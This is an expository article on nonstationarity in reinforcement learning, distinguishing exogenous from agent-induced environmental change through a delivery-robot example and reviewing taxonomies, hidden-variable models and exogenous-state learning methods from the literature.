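# Exogenous and agent-induced nonstationarity in reinforcement learning

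## What it means for an agent's environment to change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Much of its theory assumes that the rules of the program's environment stay the same while it learns. But these rules often change, as when machines wear out, prices move or people change their habits. Researchers call this *nonstationarity*. The program's own actions cause some of these changes, while others would have happened anyway. The two kinds can look alike in the data, since in both cases an action that used to work stops working.

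### Agents, states and policies

The *agent* is the program that makes the choices, and its *environment* is everything it cannot change at will. For a robot that delivers parcels around a town, the environment's *state* at each time step covers the robot's position, its battery charge and the parcels on board. The agent picks an *action*, such as turning left at a junction. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*, which might be 10 for a parcel that arrives on time. The robot's own motors are part of the environment, because the agent can send them a voltage but cannot decide how they respond to it. Wear in a motor is therefore a change in the environment, not in the agent.

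The usual formal model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) writes it as five parts, ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The *transition function* p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The *reward function* r(s, a) gives the expected reward for that action in that state. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

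A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the discounted sum of future rewards R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + ⋯. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. Some tasks divide into *episodes*, such as single working days, that each end with a reset to a starting state. Others have no natural end.

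Agents rarely see the whole state. The robot's camera shows the junction but may not show the ice on it. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, models this by adding a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives only the observation and has to work out from its history what the state probably is.

### What stays fixed in a stationary environment

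An environment is *stationary* when its transition and reward functions do not vary with time. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) lists this among the assumptions that guarantee a fixed optimal policy, and says that classical algorithms cannot help learn optimal policies when this assumption fails. In a nonstationary environment the functions need a time index, p_t and r_t, because the same action in the same state can have different transition probabilities or rewards in March and in June.

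An environment is stationary if the rule that determines how its state changes stays fixed. The state itself can change at every step, as the robot drives about, its battery drains, and parcels come and go. Outcomes can also be random. If the wheels slip one time in ten on every day of the year, the rule is still fixed because the probability of slipping stays the same.

"Stationary" also has an older meaning in statistics, which causes some confusion. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) explains that a time series is stationary when a stretch of it has the same distribution wherever the stretch begins. The robot's battery charge is not stationary in this sense, because it starts each day full and ends it low, even though the rule by which driving drains the battery never changes. In reinforcement learning, stationary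 means that the environment is fixed, so any given policy has the same expected performance whenever the agent runs it.

The best policy can vary with time even in a stationary environment. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that this is generally true when an episode lasts a fixed number of steps. A robot with ten minutes left in its shift should turn down a half-hour delivery that it would have accepted in the morning, even though the town has not changed.

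What counts as a change depends on what the designer includes in the state. The arrival of winter is an ordinary transition in a stationary MDP if the state includes the date and road conditions, but a change in p if it doesn't. Khetarpal and colleagues describe these as two complementary views of one problem, in which either the functions depend on time or they are constant and part of the state is unobserved. Gazi and colleagues similarly note that partial observability can make data look nonstationary when the underlying dynamics are stationary.

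Formally, nonstationarity is more or less a matter of how we describe the environment. Chandak and colleagues grant that any source of change can go into an unobserved state, which leaves a stationary POMDP. But describing the change this way does not give the agent the data it lacks. Standard methods for learning from one endless stationary process assume that the agent can always return to every state, and it cannot return to an earlier time. This is a good reason to keep the time-indexed description, which is also more common in work on continual learning.

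### Winter and worn motors

Suppose the robot can reach a customer by a shortcut over a hill or by the main road. In July, a parcel sent over the hill arrives on time with probability 0.95, and one sent by the main road with probability 0.8. If each on-time parcel earns a reward of 10, the expected reward is 9.5 for the hill and 8 for the main road. In January, ice cuts the hill's probability to 0.6 and its expected reward to 6, so the best policy switches to the main road. The ice would have formed even if the robot had stayed in its depot all year. This is *exogenous change*, which means that its course does not depend on what the agent does.

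Suppose the same robot works in a town without winters. It takes the hill every day, because 9.5 is higher than 8, and the climbing wears out its motors. After six months the hill's probability has again fallen to 0.6. The delivery log could be identical to the one from the snowy town, but a robot that had kept to the main road would still have motors fit for the hill. Change is *agent-induced* when, as here, its course depends on the agent's actions, policy or learning.

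Chandak and colleagues note that a robot's motors wear through natural corrosion and also according to how vigorous the robot's past actions were. They call outside change passive, agent-induced change active, and the combination hybrid, though *mixed change* is a plainer name for the last. The source, or driver, of a change is separate from its scope (which parts of the problem change) and its timing.

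A change in the environment is exogenous if it would have taken the same course had the agent behaved differently. Otherwise it is agent-induced. If a robot climbs a hill every day for six months and its motors wear down, we can't tell from its log which kind of change this is, because the log has no record of how the motors would have worn on flat ground.

### When only the learner changes

The term "nonstationarity" is also often used for a third phenomenon, which can arise "even in stationary environments", as Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) put it in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a town has no winter and a robot's motors never wear. At first the robot's policy is close to random, and it wanders near its depot. As the policy improves, the robot reaches the far side of town, and its training data fill up with steep streets that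 were there all along.

Igl and colleagues separate three shifts of this kind:

- The distribution of visited states changes, because a new policy takes the agent to new places.
- The true value of each state changes. Value means the return to expect under the present policy, so a better policy raises the value of standing at the very same junction.
- The training targets change, because of a technique known as *bootstrapping*.

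Many algorithms use bootstrapping because waiting for the full return would be slow. They train their estimate for the current state and action towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received and Q(s′, a′) is the learner's own estimate of the return from taking action a′ in the next state s′. As the estimates improve, the target changes. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with image classification, where a label such as "cat" stays the same however the classifier changes.

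In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) analyze how shifting data affect training. Many agents keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. If the buffer keeps everything, then after k + 1 episodes the newest episode makes up only 1/(k + 1) of the data, and its effect on the network's weight updates shrinks in the same proportion. This 1/k scaling holds by itself only at the last step of an episode, where there is no later estimate to bootstrap from. At earlier steps, the moving target adds a second term. They propose sampling recent experience more often.

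These shifts are a particular problem for neural networks because the same weights serve every state, so learning in one state can make the network forget what it learned in another. *Clustering-Based Weight Orthogonalization for Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated walker that learns to stand, loses the skill while learning to walk, and has to learn it again, although the task never changes. In a single layer, a training step on a walking input s₂ changes the weights by −αg s₂ᵀ, where α is the step size and g the error signal. The layer's output for a standing input s₁ therefore changes by −αg(s₂ᵀs₁), which is zero only if the two inputs are orthogonal or there is no error to correct. Ma and colleagues built a layer that removes the overlapping part of each update. Their agent averaged 823 points over 19 vision-based control tasks,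 against 752 for the best of the four methods they compared it with. This result is consistent with forgetting having hurt performance, but the evidence is indirect, since the layer might help simply by making the updates more stable, and it rests on only three random seeds per task.

The other result is a loss of *plasticity*, the network's ability to go on learning. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured it by adding random offsets to a partly trained network's outputs to make new targets, then recording what fraction of the resulting error a set number of training steps removed. They trained agents for a million steps on three simulated walking and running tasks, with sensor and motor noise held at a constant strength within each run. On the two harder tasks under heavy sensor noise, plasticity fell most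 very early in training. On the four-legged running task, most runs that never beat random behaviour also lost plasticity catastrophically. Restarting the networks from fresh weights every 200,000 steps generally helped on the two harder tasks.

On the easiest task, however, the more plastic learners did slightly worse, and in the worst case the main failure was runaway growth in the value estimates. Plasticity loss is therefore one of several causes of trouble, even when the environment's rules stay fixed.

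Changing data can do this damage even without an environment. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained shallow and deep networks to classify images. Both fitted fixed labels well, but when the researchers reshuffled the labels from time to time, the shallow networks partly recovered and the deep ones collapsed. The harm can also persist after the data stop changing. Igl and colleagues corrupted an image dataset for the first 1,000 passes of training, then trained on clean data for another 1,500. Accuracy on the training images ended up almost normal, but accuracy on unseen images stayed lower.

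Agent-induced change alters what happens when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A shift in the learner alters which states the agent visits and what it trains on but leaves p and r alone, so it is not agent-induced change, even though the agent's own policy brings it about. Chandak and colleagues accordingly call moving targets "only artifacts of the learning algorithm". Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise do not count ordinary policy updates or mismatched data as environmental shifts without further evidence.

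An engineer can roughly tell whether a drop in performance comes from the environment or the learner by running last month's saved policy again, without further learning, from the same starting conditions. A fixed policy has constant expected performance in a stationary environment, so if it earns clearly less than it did last month, the environment has changed. If it earns the same, the learner is more likely the cause, though the old policy may never visit the part of town that changed.

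Rerunning last month's policy doesn't distinguish winter from worn motors, since the policy would earn less in both cases. But the two causes call for opposite responses. If winter is the cause, the robot should learn the new best route as fast as it can. If the motors are worn, the route that looks best today may be the one doing the damage. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a robot that can walk or run, and that wears itself out faster when its learning method treats the change as external. Late parcels alone therefore don't show whether the robot should adapt to the change or stop causing it.

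## Classifying change by what changes, what drives it and when

An icy hill and worn motors can both make parcels late, so we need to describe more than the symptoms to tell these changes apart. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a change by its scope and its driver. They handle timing separately, through assumptions about how fast things may vary.

### Scope

In the most general version of the problem, every part depends on time: ⟨S(t), A(t), r(t), p(t), x(t), O(t)⟩, where O is the set of observations and x is the observation function. The scope α is the subset of {S, A, r, p, x, O} whose members differ between at least two times.

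For the delivery robot, ice on the hill changes p. Extra pay for evening deliveries changes r. S grows when the company adds a district, and A shrinks when a new law bans robots from footpaths. Dirt on the lens changes x, because the same junction now produces a blurred image. A new camera that also measures depth changes O.

Most research lets p, r or both vary. Khetarpal and colleagues found much less work on changing action sets and observation functions, and in 2022 they knew of no method that let every part vary at once. Learning requires some limit on change, because past experience can't guide future decisions if everything can change arbitrarily.

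The scope of a change doesn't determine whether the agent needs to behave differently. A light frost that cuts the hill's on-time probability from 0.95 to 0.85 changes p, but the hill still earns 8.5 per parcel against 8 for the main road. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes *virtual drift*, where the observations change but the best action for each stays the same, from *real drift*, where the best action changes too. In its example, a robot earns 10 points for touching a certain object. Adding a different object that the robot should leave alone is virtual drift, while punishing it for touching the original object is real drift. The guide counts shifts that come from the agent's own learning as mainly virtual.

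### Driver

The driver β is stationary, passive, active or hybrid. Let f(i, t) stand for any of the six parts at time t, with i as its input. For the transition function, i is a state and an action. The definitions then run as follows:

- **Stationary:** the expected value of f(i, t) is the same at all times.
- **Passive:** where the expected value differs between two times, the size of the difference is independent of the agent's action, for every action, input and pair of times.
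- **Active:** where it differs, the size of the difference depends on the action, again for every action, input and pair of times.
- **Hybrid:** the size of the difference is independent of the action in some cases and depends on it in others.

The passive condition is |E[f(i, t)] − E[f(i, t′)]| ⊥⊥ a, where ⊥⊥ means statistical independence. The active condition is the same expression with a stroke through the ⊥⊥. Plain-text copies of the preprint can lose that stroke, making the two definitions identical, but the 2022 journal version has it.

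These formulas capture the underlying idea only roughly. They compare the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose a customer raises the fee by 1 after a punctual delivery and cuts it by 1 after a late one. The size is 1 either way, so the change counts as passive, even though the robot's driving determines whether the fee rises or falls. The symbol a also stands for a single action, whereas motor wear builds up over hundreds of them. And because the active condition has to hold everywhere, one street with ordinary ice makes the whole environment hybrid.

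The prose in the same paper is safer to follow. It classifies change only by whether the agent's behaviour influences it, so its "active" and "passive" match agent-induced and exogenous.

The "stationary" category of drivers covers problems in which the task varies but is always drawn from the same probability distribution. For example, a company might send a robot each morning to a town drawn at random from a fixed list. Multi-task learning usually assumes that tasks vary in this way.

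According to Khetarpal and colleagues, the clear majority of experiments in continual reinforcement learning use passive change, while hybrid change seems the most representative of many real applications. A scripted change is easy to program and puts every method through the same sequence of events. But the reliance on passive change means that most of the experimental evidence concerns change that the agent could not have prevented.

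### Timing

Old data are useful only if the environment still resembles the one that produced them, so most theory limits how the environment may vary. One common limit is *Lipschitz continuity*:

|f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| ≤ C|t − t′| for every input i and all times t and t′.

The constant C limits how fast a probability can change. Suppose ice builds up slowly and the hill's on-time probability falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.6 over 180 days. That is just under 0.002 a day, so C = 0.002 is large enough. A probability that was correct a week ago is now off by at most 0.014, so the robot can safely average its delivery results over the past week.

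If the hill freezes in a single night, C has to be at least 0.35 a day, and after three days the bound allows any probability. The condition still holds, because any bounded quantity in discrete time satisfies it if C is large enough, but it is no longer useful. Liotet (2023) notes in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* that when time runs in steps, even smooth change can look abrupt from one step to the next.

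A *piecewise* form suits the overnight freeze better. Here f(i, t) equals f₀(i) until time t₀, then f₁(i) until t₁, and so on. The environment is stationary between switches, and the hard part is noticing that a switch has happened. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) uses this form for transitions and rewards, with switches at times T₀, T₁ and so on. In its equations, the agent cannot influence those times. That is fine for a freeze, but not for a motor that fails after a thousand climbs, because when it fails depends on the robot's route.

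Methods built on either assumption mostly just react to changes. Khetarpal and colleagues note that these methods generally treat the process behind the changes as too hard to learn. An agent that only reacts cannot learn that its own actions are part of that process.

A *variation budget* limits the total amount of change instead of its speed. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, give this version:

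B_T = Σ (‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖∞ + ‖r_t − r_{t−1}‖∞), summed from t = 2 to T.

If ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any entry, the fall from 0.95 to 0.6 adds 0.35 to the transition part of the budget, whether it takes one night or 180 days. A hill that freezes and thaws ten times adds 7. One budget can therefore cover both slow and abrupt change. When the agent causes the change, however, the budget also depends on what the agent does. A robot adds 0.35 if it wears out its motors on the hill and nothing if it keeps to the main road.

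Change can also happen between episodes or within them. If each working day is an episode, snow that falls overnight and stays all day changes the environment between episodes, and ice that melts by noon changes it within one. Liotet observes that change within an episode requires using past data more carefully, since one day's log then mixes data collected under different rules.

Liotet's own case is delay, as when the robot's commands take effect several steps after it sends them. A policy that uses only the last observed state leaves out the commands still in the queue, so the same command in the same state appears to have different effects at different times. Liotet classes this nonstationarity as active because the agent chose the queued commands. It is also smooth, because successive queues share most of their contents, and it happens within each episode. It disappears if the designer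 adds the queue to the state.

Finally, changes differ in whether old conditions return. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a taxi-driving agent that meets a morning rush, a quiet lunchtime and an evening rush every day. If it adjusts its policy only to the current traffic, it will keep forgetting how to drive in the other two conditions. When the change is one-way, such as a road closing for good, the agent should forget the old conditions. A method that keeps only recent data can therefore look excellent if it is tested only on one-way drift. Run and Ding recommend testing any memory method both where it should discard old experience and where it should recover it.

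### Can timing reveal the driver?

*Contextual Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Biedenkapp proposing research directions, classifies "context", the features that set an environment's rules, such as gravity or the weight of a payload. *Allogenic* context comes from the environment and is independent of the agent's actions, while *autogenic* context arises from the agent's own behaviour, internal state or learning. Biedenkapp argues that allogenic context mostly stays constant and occasionally jumps, while autogenic context varies continuously. If exogenous change came in jumps and agent-induced change came as drift, roughly as Biedenkapp suggests, an engineer could tell from the log which kind had occurred.

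There is some sense in this. A single climb adds very little wear, so effects that build up over many small actions tend to be gradual. A battery running down, which is Biedenkapp's example, fits the pattern, and so does Liotet's delay. But Biedenkapp offers no measurements, and some of the paper's own examples go the other way:

- It lists limb failure as autogenic. A leg that snaps in a fall changes the robot's dynamics at once.
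- It also lists goals set by a higher-level planner as autogenic, and a planner can replace one goal with another in a single step.
- It illustrates allogenic change with a robot that leaves a paved path to let a pedestrian pass and finds itself on grass. The grass was always slippery, but it was the robot's own step that brought the new friction into play. If the state includes the robot's position, no rule has changed at all. If it doesn't, the change is abrupt and agent-induced.

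Exogenous change can also be gradual. Metal corrodes and lenses gather dust slowly, without the robot causing either. Human preferences, which Biedenkapp classes as allogenic, can drift too, and may do so in response to the system that serves them. Gradual change may tend to be agent-induced, at least for robots, but the tendency is too weak to diagnose a cause. A gradual decline in the hill's on-time probability could come from worn motors or from slowly thickening ice.

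The two classes also don't exactly match agent-induced and exogenous change. Autogenic context includes the battery level, which most designers would put in the state, and the agent's own learning process, which may not change the environment's rules. Biedenkapp accepts that the labels depend on the frame of reference. For example, other agents are allogenic context if they carry out a fixed plan regardless of the learner, and autogenic if they react to it. This test of whether something reacts to the learner is the useful part of the scheme, and it doesn't depend on timing.

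### Classifications without a driver

Two other classifications from 2026 leave out the driver. Wibowo and colleagues classify a shift by the component that changes and the *regime* in which it changes. The components are the distribution of starting states, the observation mechanism, the transition dynamics, the reward mechanism and the *policy implementation*. The policy implementation changes when the same learned policy produces different actions, for instance because new hardware rounds its numbers more coarsely. The regime is whether the change happens between training and deployment, during ongoing interaction, or both. Moving obstacles count as a shift only if the way they move changes, for example from one cell per step to two.

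They trained three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid, changed one component after episode 250 of 400, and scored each algorithm's adaptation from 0 to 1. When fixed obstacles began to move, DQN scored 0.84 and PPO 0.39. When the agent's view shifted by one cell in each direction, PPO scored 0.73 and DQN 0.53. Each figure averages only five runs, and results varied a good deal between runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, the scores show that an algorithm may cope well with a change in one component but not in another. All of these changes were exogenous, because they came after episode 250 whatever the agent had done.

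Run and Ding's survey covers *in-context reinforcement learning*, in which a trained model uses the record of past actions and rewards in its input to adapt to its task without changing its weights. They classify change by its source, its temporal pattern and how observable it is. A hidden change in dynamics that comes and goes is "dynamics/recurring/latent", and an unannounced switch in rewards is "reward/abrupt/partial". Observability is a useful addition because it affects how much the agent has to infer. If the robot receives a message that the hill is closed, it only has to read the message, but otherwise it has to work out the closure from its failed trips.

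In this scheme a change in a user's preferences is a change in reward. One user might tire of jazz because a music service keeps playing it, and another might tire of it after taking up the drums in a rock band. The scheme classifies both changes as "reward/gradual/partial", even though the service caused only the first. The survey's "adversarial" temporal pattern includes strategically timed changes, so it comes close to identifying what drives a change. But it treats an opponent's strategy as a kind of timing, and it doesn't cover the bored user, who isn't an opponent.

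Run and Ding have a reasonable defence, because they ask which parts of the record are still valid, and last month's jazz ratings are out of date for both users. The cause may not matter much for deciding what to forget, but it does matter for deciding what to play next, because only the first user's boredom depends on how often the service plays jazz.

The omission also affects how people design tests. In Wibowo and colleagues' terms, the icy hill and the worn motors are the same shift, a change in transition dynamics during ongoing interaction. An engineer working from that label would probably write a simulation in which the hill's on-time probability falls to 0.6 on a set date. That is a fair test for ice, but for wear it leaves out the effect of the robot's own choices. If a robot spared its motors by taking the main road for six months, the hill's on-time probability would still be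 0.6 in the simulation, whereas with real wear it would be 0.95. Robots therefore gain nothing in this test by avoiding damage, and a method that only reacts quickly to the change looks as good as any method could.

### What the environment responds to

Agent-induced change needs to be divided further by what the environment responds to. In practice, this means dividing it by how much someone would have to know about the agent to predict the change.

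Motor wear depends on *executed actions*. A list of the robot's climbs is enough to predict the wear, so two policies that sent it up the hill on the same days would wear the motors equally. The driver definitions of Khetarpal and colleagues, which mention only the action a, fit this case best.

Other changes are responses to the *deployed policy*. Suppose the company announces that its robot will always carry parcels under 5 kilograms first. Shops respond to what the robot would do by splitting their orders into small boxes before it has made a single trip. This change can't be predicted from the robot's past actions, because it hasn't taken any yet.

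A rival courier that retrains every week responds to the *sequence of policies* that the robot's learning produces. The robot experiences the rival as part of the environment. If b is the rival's action and μ its policy, the robot faces the average that Khetarpal and colleagues give for games with several agents:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b).

Suppose the way over the hill is a narrow lane. A parcel arrives on time with probability 0.95 if the lane is clear and 0.5 if the rival is in it. When the rival uses the lane one day in five, the robot's probability of arriving on time is 0.86 and the expected reward over the hill is 8.6, which beats the main road's 8. When the rival uses it three days in five, the probability drops to 0.68 and the main road is better. The lane itself hasn't changed, only how often the rival uses it. If the rival settled on a fixed policy, the robot's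 environment would be stationary again.

This rival trained on data from the robot's earlier policies, so the robot's current policy is not enough to predict what the rival will do. For example, a robot that has just moved to the main road after months on the hill and a robot that has always used the main road now have identical policies, but their rivals may well behave differently.

A complete log of the robot's actions might also be enough to predict the rival, if the rival sees only those actions. But an engineer choosing a learning algorithm doesn't have that log yet. The choice of algorithm affects the robot's whole series of policies, and therefore the rival's training data.

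The table below classifies eight cases by scope, driver and timing. The entries depend on each case's details. For example, if the lawmakers banned robots from footpaths because this robot kept running into people, the ban would be agent-induced.

| Case | Scope | Driver | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice forms on the hill every winter | Transitions | Exogenous | Gradual or overnight; recurring |
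| A new law bans all robots from footpaths | Actions | Exogenous | Abrupt; between episodes; one-way |
| Dust settles on the camera lens | Observation function | Exogenous | Gradual; one-way until someone cleans it |
| Motors wear with climbing and corrode with age | Transitions | Mixed: executed actions and outside causes | Gradual; one-way until repair |
| A leg snaps when the robot takes a stair too fast | Transitions | Agent-induced: executed actions | Abrupt; within an episode; one-way until repair |
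| Users tire of songs that a music service repeats | Rewards | Agent-induced: executed actions | Gradual; within and between sessions; may reverse after a rest |
| Shops split their orders to suit the robot's announced rule | Transitions | Agent-induced: deployed policy | Abrupt; follows each new announcement |
| A rival courier retrains every week | Transitions | Mixed: the robot's sequence of policies and the rival's other business | A jump each week for as long as the rival keeps learning |

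## A hidden variable the agent can or cannot move

To plan for a change, an agent needs a model of how it unfolds. One model that covers both ice and worn motors adds a *hidden variable* z, an unobserved quantity that sets the current rules of the environment. The transition function becomes p(s′ | s, a, z) and the reward function becomes r(s, a, z). These functions stay fixed, and only z changes.

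In this notation, Khetarpal and colleagues write the two kinds of change as two rules for the next value of z:

- **Exogenous change:** z′ follows p(z′ | z).
- **Agent-induced change:** z′ follows p(z′ | s, a, z).

For ice, let z be either "clear" or "icy". Suppose a clear hill has a 10% chance of being icy the next day, and an icy hill has an 80% chance of staying icy. In the long run, the hill is icy one day in three, whichever road the robot takes. For wear, let z be the number of climbs so far. It goes up by one when the robot takes the hill and stays the same when the robot takes the main road. Under mixed change, z changes both on its own and because of the robot's choices.

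### Stationary in both cases

If the designer adds z to the state, both problems become stationary. The best policy for the icy hill is then a fixed rule of taking the hill when z is clear and the main road when z is icy. With the same on-time probabilities as before, this policy earns an average of 9 per parcel, compared with about 8.3 for always taking the hill and 8 for always taking the main road.

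The hidden part of the state can be the time t, as Khetarpal and colleagues show. Knowing the time is enough to account for ice that depends only on the date, but not for motor wear. On day 180, one robot may have climbed the hill 180 times and another not at all, so their motors will differ. The state therefore has to include something about the robot's own past, such as a count of its climbs.

Including z in the state removes the nonstationarity, but the robot still can't melt the ice and can still limit wear on its motors. The distinction between exogenous and agent-induced change is now one of *controllability*, meaning whether the agent's actions can affect z's future values.

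Trimponias and Dietterich (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards*, give this question a causal definition. A set of state variables X is exogenous if, at every time t before the final step H,

P(X_{t+1}, …, X_H | X_t, do(A_t = a)) = P(X_{t+1}, …, X_H | X_t) for every action a.

Here do(A_t = a) means setting the action to a, rather than observing that the agent chose it. They prove that a variable is exogenous exactly when the environment's causal graph has no directed path from any action to any later value of that variable.

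A hidden variable is exogenous only if the agent's actions don't affect it at any later step. Suppose climbing heats the motors today and hot motors wear faster tomorrow. Given today's wear, climbing today doesn't affect tomorrow's wear, but it does affect wear the day after. Testing for an effect only one step ahead would wrongly classify wear as exogenous.

### What the agent gains when it cannot move z

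When z is exogenous, its drift is the same under every policy. Chandak and colleagues express this in terms of performance: given how well a policy would do in this episode, its expected performance in the next is the same whichever policy the agent runs in between. The hill route gets worse in January by the same amount whether the robot uses it or not. (The main road may of course get worse by a different amount.)

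This no longer holds when the agent causes the change. If a robot keeps climbing the hill, its records will show every other steep route getting slower too, but those routes slow down because the robot climbs. A robot that stayed on flat ground would not see this decline. To predict that robot's performance from the first robot's records, an engineer has to correct for the effect of the climbing, which is the purpose of Chandak and colleagues' OPEN estimator.

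Exogenous events can also be replayed. If the robot has recorded a month of ice, an engineer can simulate any number of new policies against that month, because the ice would have been the same under any of them. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) applies this idea to a small investor selling shares. The investor's trades don't move the price, and the number of shares left can be calculated from the trades, so one day's prices are enough to calculate how any selling schedule would have done that day.

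The agent also doesn't have to explore to learn how z moves. Maran and colleagues split the state into a part the agent controls and a part it can't influence, and assume that the agent observes both and already knows how the controllable part works. Their algorithm, ExAVI, estimates how the other part changes by counting how often one exogenous state follows another. These counts grow whatever the agent does. An ordinary learner has to count what follows each combination of state and action, so it learns nothing about actions it doesn't try. Algorithms usually handle this by adding a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, but ExAVI has no bonus and always takes the action that currently looks best.

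They measure the benefit by regret, the total reward lost relative to the optimal policy over K episodes of H steps. Let N_x be the number of exogenous states, N_e the number of controllable states and A the number of actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the leading term in the upper bound on regret is H²√(N_x N_e A K) for UCBVI, a standard algorithm, and H²√(N_x K) for ExAVI, which is smaller by a factor of √(N_e A). They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(N_x K) on some such problem, so learning can still be slow when there are many exogenous states.

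One of the tests uses a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid with random congestion at three points. The taxi has 25 possible positions, the passenger 5 (four stops or inside the taxi) and the destination 4, which makes 500 controllable states. With six actions, √(N_e A) is about 55. ExAVI reached the optimal policy within the first few episodes, while UCBVI took thousands to do about as well. In the share-selling task, with 1,000 possible prices, a related algorithm called ExAQ converged within 10 to 100 episodes. PPO, a standard deep learning method, could reach a similar return but was unstable.

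These large gaps are not due to exogeneity alone. The new algorithms were given the full controllable dynamics, which the algorithms they were compared with had to learn, and the experiments don't separate the effect of this advantage from the effect of exogeneity. The outside processes were also exogenous by construction.

In practice, exogeneity is often an approximation. A large fund, for example, moves the price when it sells. In Maran and colleagues' other example, a reservoir operator chooses how much water to release and the weather determines the net inflow. But evaporation depends on the water's surface area, which can depend on earlier releases, so they treat inflow as exogenous only for reservoirs with nearly vertical walls and little evaporation.

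### Separating out the reward the agent cannot affect

Exogenous variables can make learning slow even when they don't affect which action is best. Trimponias and Dietterich give the example of a mobile phone network whose controller can adjust the cell towers but can't influence what customers do. If a football match overloads the network just after the controller makes a good adjustment, the adjustment looks bad. The controller needs many trials to average out such coincidences.

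Their remedy is to split the problem in two. Let X be the exogenous part of the state and E the rest, which they call endogenous. The split needs two conditions:

- **Dynamics:** P(E′, X′ | E, X, A) = P(X′ | X) P(E′ | E, X, A, X′), so that X evolves on its own.
- **Reward:** R(x, e, a) = R_exo(x) + R_end(x, e, a), so that part of the reward depends only on X.

For tasks with a fixed number of steps, they prove that the optimal value then splits in the same way:

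V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h), where h is the number of steps left.

The proof works backwards from the last step. At each step the agent chooses the action that maximizes the expected total reward, but the current and expected future exogenous rewards are the same for every action, so they can be taken out of the maximization. V_exo is therefore the value of a process with no decisions. All the decisions are in the endogenous MDP, and any policy that is optimal there is also optimal for the original problem.

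Suppose the delivery company also receives a daily tourism subsidy that does not depend on the robot and varies with a standard deviation of 10. The robot carries one parcel a day and compares the hill, worth 9.5, with the main road, worth 8. The robot needs about 390 days on each route for the difference of 1.5 to be twice its standard error. If it first subtracts the subsidy, it needs about 37 days on each route.

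Ice is harder to factor out because it lowers the reward on the hill but not on the main road. Its effect depends on the action, so it has to stay in R_end, and the policy still needs information about the ice as an input. The reward can always be split trivially by setting R_exo to zero, but the split helps only when the outside world adds or removes reward regardless of what the agent does.

Often nobody knows in advance which variables are exogenous. Trimponias and Dietterich search the agent's early experience for the largest part of the state whose next value, given its current value, depends on neither the action nor the rest of the state. They then fit a model that predicts the reward from this part alone, subtract the prediction from the reward, and continue training on the remainder.

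They tested this with PPO on synthetic problems of 5 to 50 dimensions. On the largest problem, their methods needed 40 policy updates. Ordinary PPO reached about half their performance after 65 updates and, by linear extrapolation, would match it after 132. Even the slowest version of their method took 2,009 seconds of processor time, compared with an extrapolated 2,997 for PPO. The speedup is substantial, but its exact size depends on the extrapolation.

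The search also found more exogenous dimensions than the researchers had planned. In the 50-dimensional problem, they meant the agent to influence 25 variables, but two of the three versions consistently found 49 exogenous dimensions. This was correct because the action was a single number that pushed all 25 variables in the same direction, so the agent controlled only one combination of them.

The search was less reliable when the dynamics were nonlinear. In two such problems, one version learned very badly despite finding an exogenous part of the right size. In a third, the other two versions found fewer than 4 dimensions on average with a threshold of 0.05. When the researchers loosened the threshold to 0.1, both versions found 9 dimensions and learned well. An engineer working on a real system wouldn't have a correct answer to use for tuning the threshold.

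A more basic problem is that the search tests for statistical independence, which is weaker than the causal definition. Suppose the robot has climbed the hill every day and its wear has gone up by one each day. Today's wear then perfectly predicts tomorrow's. Because the action never varied, it adds no information, and wear passes the test as exogenous. For this reason, Trimponias and Dietterich's correctness proofs assume an exploration policy that sometimes tries every action in every state.

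If the method mistakenly classed wear as exogenous, it would use wear to predict the fall in reward and then subtract that fall. The robot would then train on a reward that no longer included the main penalty for climbing.

### Outside events with lasting effects

Sometimes the current value of one variable isn't enough to predict an exogenous change. A cut in interest rates can affect share prices for months, and a flash crash can affect them for hours. *Markov Decision Processes Under External Temporal Processes* (Ayyagari and Dukkipati, 2023) studies an MDP whose transition probabilities depend on the whole history of such events. Each event depends on earlier events but not on the agent. Adding the full history to the state gives an ordinary MDP, but its state grows without limit.

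They prove that a finite history is nearly enough if old events fade fast enough. Let M_t be an upper bound on how much a single event at least t steps old can alter the current transition probabilities, and N_t the same for the probabilities of the next event. If the sums of M_t and of N_t over all t are both finite, then for any ε > 0 there is a policy that uses only the current state and the last T steps of events, and whose value is within ε of the optimum. It is enough to choose T so that

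Σ M_t < ε(1 − γ)²/4 and Σ N_t < ε(1 − γ)²/4, where both sums run from t = T + 1 to infinity.

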